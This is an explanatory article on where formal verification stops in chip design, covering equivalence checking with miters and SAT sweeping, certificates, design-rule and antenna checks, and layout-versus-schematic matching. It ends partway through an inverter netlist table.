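# Where formal checks stop in chip design

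## How a chip is designed and what a formal check is

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors and the metal wires joining them. Large processors have billions of transistors, too many to draw by hand, so engineers write the circuit as source code. Software turns the code into logic gates, and the gates into shapes that a factory can print. Each step produces a new description of the same circuit and can introduce a mistake. A mistake found after manufacturing is expensive because the factory cannot patch the circuits of a finished chip. It has to replace the masks, which are the stencils through which it prints each layer, and then make a new batch. Design teams therefore compare the descriptions with one another, and with written rules, before sending anything to the factory. Some of these comparisons are proofs, and engineers call the practice of making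 them formal verification.

### From specification to tape-out

An adder might have two 4-bit inputs, a and b, and a 5-bit output. Its specification is one sentence: the output equals a + b for all whole numbers a and b from 0 to 15. (The largest sum is 30, which needs a fifth bit.) A processor's specification is a much longer document, the instruction set architecture (ISA), which defines what each machine instruction does to registers and memory. The microarchitecture is how a particular processor carries out those instructions, with its pipelines, caches and predictors.

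The designer then writes the block at register-transfer level (RTL), the source code of a chip, which specifies what each register holds after every clock cycle. Verilog is a common language for it. Teaching slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) show this adder written in two ways. One version is a single line, `assign sum = a + b`. The other chains four full adders, small circuits that add two bits and an incoming carry to produce a sum bit and an outgoing carry. Each passes its carry to the next, and the last carry becomes the fifth output bit. Even at this stage, a formal check can test whether the two versions describe the same function.

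A synthesis program translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. It takes the gates from a library of ready-made cells made for one factory process. The open library for the 130-nanometre process of SkyWater, an American chip manufacturer, includes a full adder. According to the cell description that Google hosts, the adder has inputs A, B and CIN, outputs SUM and COUT, and four power pins. The power pins have no counterpart in the RTL, which describes the addition but not the power supply.

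Layout comes next. In *Physical Design of UET-RVMCU*, Azhar, Kamal and colleagues (2026) took a small microcontroller through this stage with free tools. After synthesis, they fixed the block outlines and pin positions. Software then placed the cells, built the tree of wires that distributes the clock, and routed the remaining connections through the metal layers. This produced a GDSII file, which holds the shapes for each printed layer. The team then ran two checks. A design-rule check (DRC) tests the shapes against the factory's geometric rules, such as the smallest permitted gap between two wires. A layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) extracts a circuit from the shapes and compares it with the netlist. The team also extracted the electrical properties of the finished wires and used them to update the timing analysis, because wire delays are only estimates before routing. Commercial tools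 follow the same stages. *Using Open Source EDA Tools in ASICs for HEP* (2025) compared matching free and commercial flows for high-energy physics.

When the checks pass, the team releases the file to the factory. Engineers call this release tape-out, after the magnetic tapes that once carried the data. A design error found only after tape-out is called an escape.

### The design, the reference and the model

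A formal check is a proof that covers every case its model allows. Stated in full, it has three parts: the design, the reference with which the check compares it, and the model in which the comparison takes place. For the adder, the design could be the netlist and the reference the one-line RTL. The model could be Boolean logic, in which every wire carries 0 or 1 and gates respond at once. The check then proves:

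for all a and b from 0 to 15, netlist(a, b) = RTL(a, b).

If the designer had declared the RTL output with four bits instead of five, 15 + 1 would come out as 0. Synthesis would build a circuit that does the same, so the equation would still hold even though the RTL, which is the reference, is wrong. The equation would also hold if the carry took longer than a clock cycle to pass through the four cells, because the model doesn't include time.

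Cohn made this point in the late 1980s in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, drawing on her own work on Viper, a microprocessor that researchers at the British Ministry of Defence had designed for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear plant control. She argued that a proof links a model of what the architect intended to a model of the physical chip, but cannot confirm that either model is accurate. Viper's top-level specification described how the machine fetches and executes instructions but did not cover an external reset, so no proof against that specification could have caught a faulty reset.

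The Viper project also revealed errors in the specification. The manufactured chips did not appear to share them, probably because the manufacturers had worked from different documents. When Cohn first translated a block diagram into logic, she swapped two line names and kept deriving plausible results from the faulty version until an unsystematic inspection revealed the mistake. Promotional material described Viper's gate-level design as proven, although to Cohn's knowledge nobody had done a formal proof at or near that level.

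Harrison (2007), in *Floating-Point Verification*, describes the same situation as a chain from the actual requirements to a mathematical specification, then a mathematical model, and finally the actual system. Proof connects the specification to the model. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer had used the gap between the model and the actual system to attack the whole idea of program verification. Harrison, who worked on verification at Intel, thought that such objections did little to hold the practice back and that the main obstacle was the difficulty of the proofs. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, grants that all models simplify but answers that Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who would abandon testing altogether. That seems right, but it doesn't answer Cohn's narrower demand that anyone who calls a chip verified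 should name the models.

### Simulation and the number of cases

In simulation, engineers run a description of the circuit on chosen or random inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Simulation remains the dominant method, according to *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026). The 4-bit adder has 16 × 16 = 256 input pairs, so a simulator can try them all in an instant, which amounts to a proof. A 64-bit divider has 2^64 possible values for each operand, so there are 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion computers, each testing a billion pairs a second, would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

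Real simulators are far slower than that. In *Efficient and Exhaustive Floating Point Verification Using Sequential Equivalence Checking*, Pouarz and Agrawal, who worked at the toolmaker Mentor Graphics and at Arm, put simulating an operation on every pair of 16-bit operands at 150 days of processor time. That is 2^32 pairs, or roughly 330 a second. At that rate, two 32-bit operands would take about 1.8 billion years. Pouarz and Agrawal instead proved an adder for two 64-bit floating-point numbers equivalent to Arm's C/C++ reference model. The proof took about five hours, after they split the inputs into nine combinations of ranges.

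Without a proof, a design team has to rely on testing a sample of the possible inputs. *A Mechanically Checked Proof of IEEE Compliance of the Floating Point Multiplication* (Russinoff, 1998) describes work on the multiplication, division and square root of AMD's K7 processor. The first attempts at a proof revealed two design flaws that some 80 million test vectors had missed. For the 64-bit divider, 80 million pairs would be about one in 4 × 10^30 of the possible inputs. That fraction makes testing look worse than it is, because testers choose inputs that they think are likely to expose errors, but they have only their judgement to rely on for the inputs they don't test. Chipmakers had particular reason to worry about arithmetic after 1994, when Intel's Pentium turned out to divide some numbers wrongly.

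Russinoff's theorem has the same three parts as the adder theorem. The reference was the IEEE standard for floating-point numbers, which requires each result to equal the exact answer after rounding. The model consisted of operations on strings of bits. The design was a formal description derived from a C program used for early tests, so the proof did not apply directly to the gates.

### The programs that find or check proofs

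Methods that apply to fewer problems tend to need less human help, and Harrison orders the field's techniques by this trade-off. SAT solvers, at the automatic end, take a formula built from true-or-false variables and either find values that make it true or establish that none exist. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written RTL, frames the comparison of two circuits as the question of whether any input can make their outputs differ. If no values satisfy the corresponding formula, the circuits agree on every input. No method is fast on all formulas unless P = NP, as Harrison notes in a set of lecture slides, yet solvers are often surprisingly good in practice.

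A binary decision diagram represents a function as a graph of yes-or-no tests on its inputs, with duplicate parts merged. Under one fixed order of tests, equal functions have identical graphs, so two circuits can be compared by comparing their graphs. Memory limits this method because some graphs grow too large. An adder's graph stays small if the order is well chosen, but the graph of a multiplier grows exponentially with the multiplier's width under every order.

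The behavior of a circuit with registers depends on stored values as well as current inputs. A model checker determines whether any sequence of inputs can lead such a circuit from its starting state to one that violates a given property. Most current hardware checkers rely on property directed reachability, the subject of *Beyond Lemma Sharing* (2026). This algorithm gradually builds a condition that is true at the start, that every clock cycle preserves, and that is false in every state that violates the property. Finding such a condition proves that the circuit can never reach a violating state. Model checking is difficult because each additional register bit doubles the number of conceivable states. According to *QiMeng-TheoremV* (2026), model checking of complex arithmetic often degrades into bounded checks, which cover only a limited number of clock cycles.

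A proof assistant, such as ACL2, Rocq or Lean, checks a mathematical argument that a person or another program supplies. It can handle general mathematics and circuits of arbitrary size, but it takes much more work. Russinoff, for example, gave ACL2 some 250 definitions and 3,000 lemmas. Engineers also combine the methods. In *Proof Engineering in the Large*, Kaivola and Kohatsu verified the divider of Intel's Pentium 4 by guiding a theorem prover by hand and leaving the low-level steps to an automatic model checker.

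### Refinement

Equality is often too much to ask. A specification might let a memory answer two pending reads in either order, while the actual memory always answers the earlier one first. The two are not equal, yet nothing is wrong. What holds between them is refinement: every behaviour of the implementation is one that the specification allows, or, as sets,

behaviours(implementation) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

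Comparing a processor with its ISA also requires a function that extracts the values of the ISA's registers and memory from the processor's state while many instructions are still unfinished. This function is called a refinement map, and *Global Microprocessor Correctness in the Presence of Transient Execution* (2025) uses one to define a correct processor.

*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves a refinement for a processor whose cores may start a later instruction before an earlier one. Because refinement is transitive, the proof can use an intermediate description of a core that runs one instruction at a time. Refinement is also compositional, meaning that if a part refines its specification, a system containing the part refines the same system with the specification in the part's place. The theorem covers any number of cores, any program and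 any length of run. It does not cover caches, because the proof connects the cores to abstract memories.

A design can differ harmlessly from its specification and still fail a refinement check. The CHERIoT-Ibex processor keeps tags that mark which pointers are valid, and it clears some that its specification would preserve. This only makes the processor stricter, but the specification allows just one outcome here. The proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (2025) therefore uses a stricter version of the specification as its reference.

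What a formal check covers depends on how behaviour is defined. Lee and Kang define it as the list of calls and responses at a module's interface. Their definition excludes the time a call takes, so it does not cover the timing that Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, uses to read secrets.

### Timing, and what each check leaves out

Static timing analysis checks whether signals reach registers at the right time, which is one of the things Boolean logic leaves out. It adds up the gate and wire delays along every path between registers, without simulating any inputs. It then computes each path's slack, which is the latest permissible arrival time of the signal minus its actual arrival time. In the 4-bit adder, the slowest path runs along the carry. If the carry needs 7 nanoseconds and the clock allows 10, the slack is 3 nanoseconds. If the slack is negative, a register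 may store a wrong value. The analysis also looks for signals that change too early, while a register is still storing the previous value.

Temperature, supply voltage and manufacturing variations alter the delays, so tools repeat the calculation for several extreme combinations of these, called corners. *CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) used a slow, a typical and a fast corner. At a corner, the tools treat all gates as slow or fast together, which is only roughly true of a real chip.

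| Check | What it examines | Reference | What the model leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence checking | One description of the circuit, such as the netlist | Another description, such as the RTL | Delays, voltages and heat; any purpose that the reference fails to express |
| Design-rule check (DRC) | The shapes on each layer of the layout | The factory's geometric rules | What circuit the shapes form and what it computes |
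| Layout versus schematic (LVS) | The circuit extracted from the layout | The netlist | Whether the netlist computes the right thing, and how fast |
| Formal property verification | Every state the RTL can reach | Written properties, under assumptions about the inputs | Behaviour that no property mentions; inputs that the assumptions exclude; physical effects |
| Static timing analysis | Signal arrival times on every path | The clock period and the timing limits of the registers | The values the signals carry; variation that the corners do not capture |

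A design that passes one check can still fail another. In a test by Xiong and colleagues, an AI system designed circuits for 50 small exercises. Of these, 47 passed DRC and 47 passed LVS, but only 35 passed a simulation of their behaviour. In the larger run from which these 50 came, a set of eight one-bit registers reached a finished layout although its reset failed the simulation. The layout tools did not detect the failure because nothing in their references concerned resets. A chip can pass all five checks and still be wrong, so the question is which errors none of them covers.

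## Equivalence checking between two descriptions of a circuit

Between the first RTL description and tape-out, programs and engineers rewrite a circuit many times. After synthesis, an optimizer may make the netlist smaller or faster, and an engineer may patch it by hand. Equivalence checkers prove that each new description gives the same outputs as the old one for the same inputs. In *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping*, Biere, Fazekas and colleagues (2024) call equivalence checking one of the oldest and most successful industrial uses of formal verification.

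### The miter

Most checks of RTL against a netlist are combinational, meaning they cover the logic between registers, one clock cycle at a time. Synopsys' *What Is Equivalence Checking* divides the work into setup, mapping and comparison. The tool reads both descriptions, then pairs each register in one with a register in the other. The logic that feeds a register or an output pin is called its cone. The tool treats the stored values as free inputs, like the signals on the input pins, and proves that paired cones compute the same function. If paired registers start with equal values, it follows by induction that the two circuits behave the same over any number of cycles, because equal values always lead to equal outputs and equal next values.

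To compare two cones, the tool joins them into one circuit called a miter. Both cones receive the same inputs, and each pair of corresponding outputs feeds an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. If there are several pairs, an OR gate combines the XOR outputs. The cones are equivalent exactly when no input makes the miter output 1.

Here are two circuits of three gates each, with inputs a and b. Inversions count as part of a gate.

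- Circuit P: p1 = a OR b; p2 = NOT (a AND b); output p = p1 AND p2.
- Circuit Q: q1 = a AND (NOT b); q2 = (NOT a) AND b; output q = q1 OR q2.

The miter's output is m = p XOR q. A SAT solver receives each gate as a few clauses, which are conditions joined by OR. For a gate g = x AND y, the clauses are (NOT g OR x), (NOT g OR y) and (g OR NOT x OR NOT y). One more clause requires m = 1, and the solver searches for values that satisfy all the clauses.

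To do the search by hand, assume m = 1, which means that p and q differ. Suppose first that p = 1 and q = 0, so p1 and p2 are both 1 while q1 and q2 are both 0. If a = 1, then q1 = 0 forces b = 1, but that makes p2 = 0, a contradiction. If a = 0, then p1 = 1 forces b = 1, but that makes q2 = 1, also a contradiction. Now suppose p = 0 and q = 1. Then q1 or q2 is 1, so exactly one of a and b is 1. But that makes p1 and p2 both 1, so p = 1, which contradicts p = 0. Both cases are impossible, so m is never 1 and P and Q are equal.

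Suppose instead that a faulty tool drops the inverter on input a of Q's second gate. The result is circuit R, with r1 = a AND (NOT b), r2 = a AND b, and r = r1 OR r2.

| a | b | p | q | p XOR q | r | p XOR r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This time the solver finds an answer, such as a = 0 and b = 1. An engineer can feed these values to both circuits in a simulator and trace where the circuits start to differ.

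### Merging internal signals

Liu and Young point out in *Simulation-based Parallel Sweeping* that combinational equivalence is co-NP-complete, so like SAT it has no known method that is always fast. Large designs are tractable because the two versions usually have many internal signals in common. Tools first convert both circuits to an and-inverter graph, in which every node is a two-input AND gate and any connection may carry an inversion. If two nodes have the same inputs, the tool immediately merges them, a step called structural hashing.

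Sweeping finds and merges signals that are equal but built differently. The tool simulates the miter on random inputs and groups the nodes that always have the same value. Matching values don't prove that nodes are equal, so the tool then tries to prove pairs from each group equal, starting near the inputs. It merges the two nodes if the proof succeeds. If the proof fails, the input that separates them also helps to split other groups. When a SAT solver does the proofs, the method is called SAT sweeping. In a larger design that contained P on one side and Q on the other, the tool would merge p and q early. Gates that read p on one side and q on the other would then have the same inputs, and structural hashing could merge many of them without further search.

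Without such help, a SAT solver can fail on problems that look trivial. Biere and colleagues gave their solver 324 miters that each compared a circuit with a copy of itself. It proved all 324 with merging techniques and 296 without them. On 324 harder miters, which compared circuits with optimized versions, it proved 309 with these techniques and 298 without them. ABC, an open tool from Berkeley with a dedicated sweeping engine, proved 320 of the harder miters.

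Liu and Young tested much larger miters, with 6 to 62 million nodes. Their engine proves candidate pairs by trying all input values of small regions on a graphics processor (GPU), then passes whatever is left to ABC. The combination settled all nine test cases, in 79 seconds to 33 hours. On the slowest, a logarithm circuit, the commercial checker Conformal also took about 33 hours, and ABC alone had not finished after 122 days. These problems are easier than their node counts suggest, since each circuit consists of 32 to 1,024 copies of a smaller one. *SMT-Sweep* (2025) saves work in another way, by comparing whole numbers instead of single bits, and reports an average speed-up of about 44 times over bit-level SAT sweeping.

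### Why multipliers and dividers resist

Arithmetic circuits are much harder to check. In *FastLEC*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) timed a SAT solver on miters of two multipliers. It needed 0.45 seconds for 8-bit operands and 435 seconds for 12-bit operands, and gave no answer at 13 bits. Trying every input on one GPU worked better, taking 2 seconds at 16 bits and 16 minutes at 20 bits, but at 64 bits there are far too many input pairs to try.

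A multiplier adds up many partial products, each the AND of one bit from each operand. Two designs can add them in different orders, so most of their intermediate sums differ even though the final product is the same. This leaves few signals to merge. The sums also depend heavily on XOR gates. A 0 at one input of an AND gate fixes the output, but the output of an XOR gate can't be determined until both inputs are known, so the solver can rule out little early on. Theoretical results also suggest that the problem is hard. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026) concerns the identity (xy)z = x(yz) and resolution, the proof system behind most SAT solvers. *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) proves that certain intermediate formulas linking the parts of a proof about an arithmetic miter must be large.

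Zhang and colleagues' tool predicts whether SAT solving, a binary decision diagram or exhaustive simulation will be fastest for each part of a miter. It proved 340 of 368 miters from arithmetic-heavy designs within an hour each on 32 processor cores, and all 368 with a GPU. ABC's standard checker, which uses one core, proved 67.

For full-size multipliers the best methods use algebra, as Kaufmann and Saccomani (2026), in *Composing SAT and Algebraic Certificates in Lean for End-to-End Circuit Verification*, describe. NOT x becomes 1 − x, and x AND y becomes xy. Because x is 0 or 1, x² can always be replaced by x. Circuit P then becomes

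p = (a + b − ab)(1 − ab) = a + b − 2ab,

and Q reduces to the same polynomial, which proves them equal without any search. For a multiplier, the tool starts from S − A·B, where S is the number that the output bits form and A and B are the operands. It replaces each gate's output by the gate's polynomial, working back from the outputs to the inputs. If everything cancels, the circuit multiplies correctly. The reference is multiplication itself, so nobody has to supply a second circuit.

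Fast adders in a multiplier's last stage make the polynomials grow extremely large. One tool, AMULET2, replaces such an adder with a simple one and uses a SAT solver to prove that the replacement doesn't change the circuit's function. Another, TalisMan2, guesses linear relations between signals, such as 2c + u = x + y + z for a full adder with sum bit u and carry c, and proves each guess with a SAT solver. Each tool verified all 192 multipliers in a benchmark set with 64-bit operands.

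This recent work has no comparable result for dividers. A divider finds its quotient digit by digit, and each digit depends on the remainder from the previous step, so the logic forms a long chain. Square-root circuits have a similar structure, and the one Liu and Young tested had a longest path of 5,058 gates, compared with 274 in their multiplier. Their GPU engine removed less than 1% of the square-root circuit's miter, and ABC needed almost six hours for the rest.

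### Moved registers and C models

Combinational checking depends on a one-to-one match between registers, which some optimizations break. Retiming, for example, moves registers across gates to shorten the slowest path or to save registers. Suppose a circuit stores input x in register a and input y in register b, and outputs a AND b. A retimed version computes x AND y first and stores only the result, in register c. The outputs are always the same, but the retimed version has no registers that match a and b.

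A sequential check joins the complete circuits, registers included, in a miter and proves that no sequence of inputs makes the miter's output 1. The usual proof is an invariant, the kind of condition that a model checker builds. In this example, the invariant is c = a AND b. It holds at the start if all three registers begin at 0, and every clock cycle preserves it because a becomes x, b becomes y and c becomes x AND y. It also implies that the outputs agree. Seufert and Scholl (2026), in *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling*, note that checking such an invariant is coNP-complete, as is combinational equivalence, while general sequential equivalence is PSPACE-complete, which is believed to be harder.

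Their tool simulates the circuits to guess which signals always agree and builds an invariant from the guesses. On 21 benchmark circuits that had only been retimed, it proved every case within the one-hour time limit. When ordinary logic optimization followed the retiming, their tool, ABC's sequential checker and a leading general model checker all failed on one circuit, a PCI bus bridge. Large companies may avoid the problem instead. Feng, Gutierrez and colleagues report in *Using Model Checking to Prove Constraints of Combinational Equivalence Checking* that AMD's designs were too large for sequential checking, so the company's design rules guaranteed a one-to-one match.

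The reference can also be a program in C or C++, which has no clock at all. If the RTL is a pipeline that takes L cycles, the tool proves that

output at cycle t = f(inputs at cycle t − L),

where f is the C function. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* (2026) describes such a check, which starts from an arbitrary state of the RTL and holds the resets inactive. This kind of comparison is how Pouarz and Agrawal proved their floating-point adder. Its weaknesses, as listed in *Formal that "Floats" High* (2025), are poor scaling on arithmetic, the work of maintaining the C model, and differences in meaning between C and hardware. Shifting a 32-bit number by 40 places, for example, is undefined in C, while a circuit always produces some value. *Formal that "Floats" High* therefore proposes comparing RTL with RTL.

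### Certificates

Equivalence checkers are large programs and have bugs. When a SAT solver finds an input that makes the miter 1, anyone can confirm it by simulation. A claim that no such input exists is harder to confirm, so modern solvers can write a certificate, which is a list of clauses that each follow from earlier ones, as y follows from (x OR y) and (NOT x OR y). The list ends with the empty clause, which is a contradiction. In the LRAT format, each step also lists the earlier clauses it uses, so a small checker can replay the proof without searching. Biere and colleagues used a separate program to check the proofs for the 309 optimized miters their solver settled, and it accepted all of them. For solvers that run on many processors, SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026), a research group's announcement, reports that a formally verified checker can check the proof while the solver runs, and that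 this takes less than 20% more time than unverified checking.

In sequential checking, the invariant can serve as the certificate, since testing an invariant is much easier than finding one. Checking Seufert and Scholl's certificates took under 10 seconds in all but three cases. ABC's sequential checker doesn't produce certificates.

A valid certificate can still be about the wrong circuit. Kaufmann and Saccomani point out that the two multiplier tools each produced an algebraic certificate and a SAT certificate, but nothing tied either certificate to the original circuit file. If a tool misread the file or compared the wrong pair of adders, both certificates could pass and the multiplier could still be faulty. To fix this, they have the proof assistant Lean read the circuit file itself, recompute the formulas and combine both certificates into a single theorem. Lean checks each of the 192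 theorems in under seven minutes. Users must still trust the theorem's statement, including the list of which input pin carries which operand bit, and Lean's compiler for the final evaluation.

### A chain of equalities

According to the trade site Design & Reuse, a netlist that has passed the check usually becomes the reference for the next version. If the RTL is equivalent to the first netlist, and the first netlist is equivalent to the edited one, then the RTL is equivalent to the edited one. Each comparison is between similar circuits, on which sweeping works best. Teams rarely compare the final netlist directly with the RTL, which can be difficult and slow.

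Teams do most of their simulation on the RTL, and as Feng and colleagues note, those results apply to the gates only if the gates are equivalent to the RTL. But equivalence checking also requires later descriptions to reproduce the RTL's errors. If the RTL contains a wrong entry in a division table, the kind of error that caused the Pentium division bug, every later description must behave as if it had the same wrong entry to pass. If an engineer corrected the entry only in the netlist, the check would fail. Equivalence checking therefore protects a design against mistakes made after the first description, but engineers need another way to establish that the first description is right.

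Each comparison in the chain also has its own assumptions. If one comparison assumes that the chip's test mode is off, for instance, the whole chain proves nothing about test mode. Engineers can guard against this by recording the assumptions of every comparison and, where the tools are capable of it, also comparing the final netlist with the original RTL.

### How a pass can mislead

Matching the wrong registers usually causes a false alarm rather than a false proof, because the cones then differ. If every cone agrees even under a strange pairing, the induction still works, provided that the paired registers start with equal values and the pins are paired correctly. The risk of a false proof comes from what the pairing omits, such as different reset values or registers without partners. If a register has no partner, the tool in *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion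 by Reading the Generated C++* checks a limited number of cycles (eight by default) and labels the result "bounded" instead of reporting a proof. A team should likewise treat unmatched registers and pins as failures, and check reset values separately.

A black box is a block, often a memory or an analogue circuit, for which the tool reads only the pins. The tool treats the block's outputs as free inputs and compares nothing inside, so the wrong version of a memory could pass. Another article on Design & Reuse lists careless black-box models among the oversights that can lead to a chip failing at the customer's end. AMD required its tape-out check to pass without any black boxes. If a block has no description that the tool can read, the team needs to check that block separately against its own specification.

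Constraints make the tool ignore certain values. They are often necessary because a combinational check tries register values that can never occur. Feng and colleagues give an example in which a 4-bit register B always holds exactly one 1. The RTL copies B to the output if B has a single 1 and outputs 1111 otherwise, while the netlist always copies B. The tool reports a difference at B = 1011, which is impossible in the real circuit, and a constraint that B has exactly one 1 removes the false alarm. But if the netlist wrongly inverted B and someone entered the constraint B = 0000, both circuits would output 1111 and the check would pass, although the netlist would be wrong in every state that can occur. AMD's engineers added constraints only when a false alarm required them, then tried to prove them with a model checker. Some proofs made no progress for days, and the engineers had to check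 those constraints by simulation instead, so the equivalence result depended partly on tests.

Equivalence checking can also miss bugs that involve unknown values. In Verilog, a designer can assign the value x. A synthesis tool may replace x with either 0 or 1, but a simulator treats it as unknown, and a simulated `if` treats an unknown condition as false. *The Dangers of Living with an X* (Turpin, 2003), written at Arm, shows how this difference can hide a bug. In its example, a signal s is x when input i1 is 0, and otherwise equals input i2. The output is 0 if s is 1, and otherwise equals i2. In simulation, i1 = 0 and i2 = 1 give an output of 1. But synthesis may set s = i2 in all cases, which makes the output always 0. The default equivalence check still passes, because it allows the netlist to have any value where the reference has x.

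YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains, for an open-source checker, that this one-way comparison is a form of refinement. It is a correct test of the synthesis tool, but it doesn't show that the netlist behaves as the RTL did in simulation. Turpin recommends a stricter mode that tries both values of every x, and proofs that the circuit never reaches the assignments in question. *Practical Approach Using a Formal App to Detect X-Optimism-Related RTL Bugs* describes formal analysis of a power-management controller and an audio module, both of which had bugs that simulation had masked in this way.

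The last problem arises when the reference is derived from the design itself. *Translation Validation of SystemVerilog-to-SystemC RTL Conversion by Reading the Generated C++* examines a converter that produces C++ from RTL, and a proof that the two agree is good evidence that the conversion worked. *RTLREX* (2026) uses a language model to reconstruct readable RTL from a netlist and then checks that the two are equivalent. In both cases, any error in the original is also in the copy. If a team later used the copy as its reference, the original would pass even if it computed the wrong result. A reference with a separate origin guards against this, such as a C model that other engineers wrote from the specification or, for a multiplier, the equation S = A·B.

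## Checks on the layout: design rules and layout versus schematic

Equivalence checking ends at the netlist, but the factory prints the shapes in the layout, where two wires can touch when they shouldn't even if the netlist is correct. The design-rule check (DRC) and the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS) look for such mistakes. Electrical-rule checks look for connections that would be wrong in almost any circuit, such as a transistor gate that nothing drives.

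### Width, spacing and enclosure

Most factories keep their rules confidential, but SkyWater's *Periphery Rules* lists many of the rules for its 130-nanometre process. Each layer has its own limits, given in micrometres (µm), which are thousandths of a millimetre. These are some of the limits for metal 1, the lowest of the five main metal layers.

| Rule for metal 1 | Limit | What could go wrong otherwise |
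|---|---|---|
| Width of a wire | At least 0.140 µm | The wire may break |
| Spacing between wires | At least 0.140 µm | The wires may touch |
| Spacing to a very wide wire | At least 0.280 µm | The wires may touch, as wide shapes print differently |
| Enclosure of a contact by metal | At least 0.030 µm on every side | A slightly misplaced contact may miss the metal |
| Area of a shape | At least 0.083 µm² | A tiny shape may not print or may come loose |
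| Density, for copper wiring | At most 77% metal in a window of 50 × 50 µm | Polishing may leave the layer uneven |

For the density rule, the tool moves the window across the chip in 25 µm steps. The other rules apply to single shapes or close neighbours. A finished layout is a fixed set of shapes, so the tool can test all of them without trying any inputs.

Suppose two parallel wires on metal 1 are each 0.140 µm wide. The first runs from x = 0 to x = 0.140 µm, and the second from x = 0.265 to x = 0.405 µm. The gap between them is 0.265 − 0.140 = 0.125 µm, which is 0.015 µm less than the required 0.140 µm. A program can find this error by growing every shape by half the required spacing, 0.070 µm, on each side. The grown wires overlap by 0.015 µm, and the tool reports the location. The designer makes the gap legal by moving the second wire to start at x = 0.280 µm.

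Now suppose the first wire needs a contact to the layer below. Contacts are squares with sides of 0.170 µm, wider than the wire, so the metal around the contact has to widen to 0.170 + 2 × 0.030 = 0.230 µm. If the contact sits in the middle of the wire, the metal extends to x = 0.185. The gap shrinks to 0.095 µm, and the second wire has to move again, to x = 0.325, or bend around the contact. Routing software makes millions of such adjustments, so teams rerun DRC after every change.

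### Charge on long wires

Antenna rules also account for the order in which the factory builds the layers. Plasma, an electrically charged gas, etches the metal into wires, and the metal collects charge from it. Silvaco's *Antenna Rule Checks in Savage* explains that if a wire already connects to a transistor's gate, the charge can damage the gate oxide, the thin insulating layer under the gate.

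The rules that Ansell (2020) added to SkyWater's documentation in *Merge pull request #127 from mithro/more-docs* limit the ratio of exposed metal to gate area. For metal 1, the exposed part is the side walls of the wire, so the condition is

(perimeter × thickness) / gate area ≤ 400.

The metal is 0.35 µm thick, so with a gate of 1 µm², its perimeter can be at most 400 / 0.35 ≈ 1,143 µm, which allows a narrow wire about 570 µm long. A designer who needs a longer wire can attach a diode that drains the charge into the silicon. A diode of 1 µm² raises the limit from 400 to 400 + 400 + 2,200 = 3,000, enough for about 4,280 µm of wire.

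GlobalFoundries' *8.0 Antenna Ratio Rules* recommends another repair, which is to cut the wire near the gate and bridge the cut on a higher metal layer. The long part of the wire is then disconnected from the gate while the factory etches the lower layer. Antenna rules differ between factories, so a layout that is legal at one can be illegal at another. GlobalFoundries has the same limit of 400 for metal 1 as SkyWater, but its metal is 0.54 µm thick, so the same gate allows only about 370 µm of wire. Its limit for polysilicon, the gate material, is 200, while SkyWater's is 50.

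### Where the rules come from

Process engineers derive the limits from device physics, measurements and experience. Kelley and Ansell published many of the assumptions behind SkyWater's numbers in *docs*. Some are physical, such as that two neighbouring n-type regions need at least 0.23 µm between them, or current may flow between them through the silicon underneath. The rule for drawn shapes is 0.270 µm. Other assumptions are statistical, such as a tolerance of 0.032 µm for process variation, set at three standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about 0.3% of them exceed this tolerance.

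Some of the numbers look more like judgement calls. One width has the note "requirement based on exp data". One spacing between wells, the large doped regions that hold transistors, is rounded up from the rules of what seems to be an older process and has the remark "IGK request". The list also has a correction factor of 2 for spacing to a very wide wire. The spacing does double on metal 1, but on metal 3 it rises only from 0.300 to 0.400 µm.

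The rules thus summarize what the factory can usually print, with margins based on its experience. SkyWater's mature process has produced many commercial parts, which is good evidence for its rules. But a clean DRC result doesn't prove that a shape will work. How a shape prints depends on everything around it that affects the light from the mask, while most rules cover only one shape or one pair. Factories with advanced processes often respond by allowing fewer kinds of shapes. A violation doesn't prove that a chip will fail, either. For example, SkyWater lets six named cells enclose a contact by 0.005 µm of metal instead of 0.030 µm.

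The automatic design rule check (DRC) does not cover some of the published rules. In electromigration, current gradually carries metal atoms away until a wire fails. SkyWater marks its layout guidelines for preventing this as not checked by DRC. It also marks some shapes, including the 0.170 µm contacts, as differing in size on silicon from the drawing. SkyWater recommends but does not require doubling the vias, which connect one metal layer to the next, so that a connection still works if one via fails to form.

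Some chips made from a clean layout do not work, because widths, thicknesses and doping vary across a wafer and between wafers. The share of chips that work is called the yield. DRC reports whether the layout meets each rule and does not predict the yield.

### How LVS matches two circuits

LVS first finds the devices in the layout's shapes. KLayout's *LVS Introduction*, part of the manual for an open-source layout program, shows this with an inverter, a circuit of two transistors that turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. There is a transistor wherever a strip of polysilicon crosses a doped region of silicon. The strip is the gate, and the doped areas on either side are the source and drain. N-type doping makes the transistor an NMOS, which conducts when its gate is 1, and p-type doping makes it a PMOS, which conducts when its gate is 0. The silicon underneath is a fourth terminal, the bulk.

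The tool then traces the wires. KLayout's script lists which layers connect where they overlap: doped regions and polysilicon to contacts, contacts to metal 1, metal 1 to vias, and vias to metal 2. Shapes joined this way form one net. If the bulk terminals connect to the power supply and to ground, the tool extracts the following netlist for the inverter.

| Device | Gate | Source | Drain | Bulk |
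|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS transistor | IN | VDD (power) | OUT | VDD |
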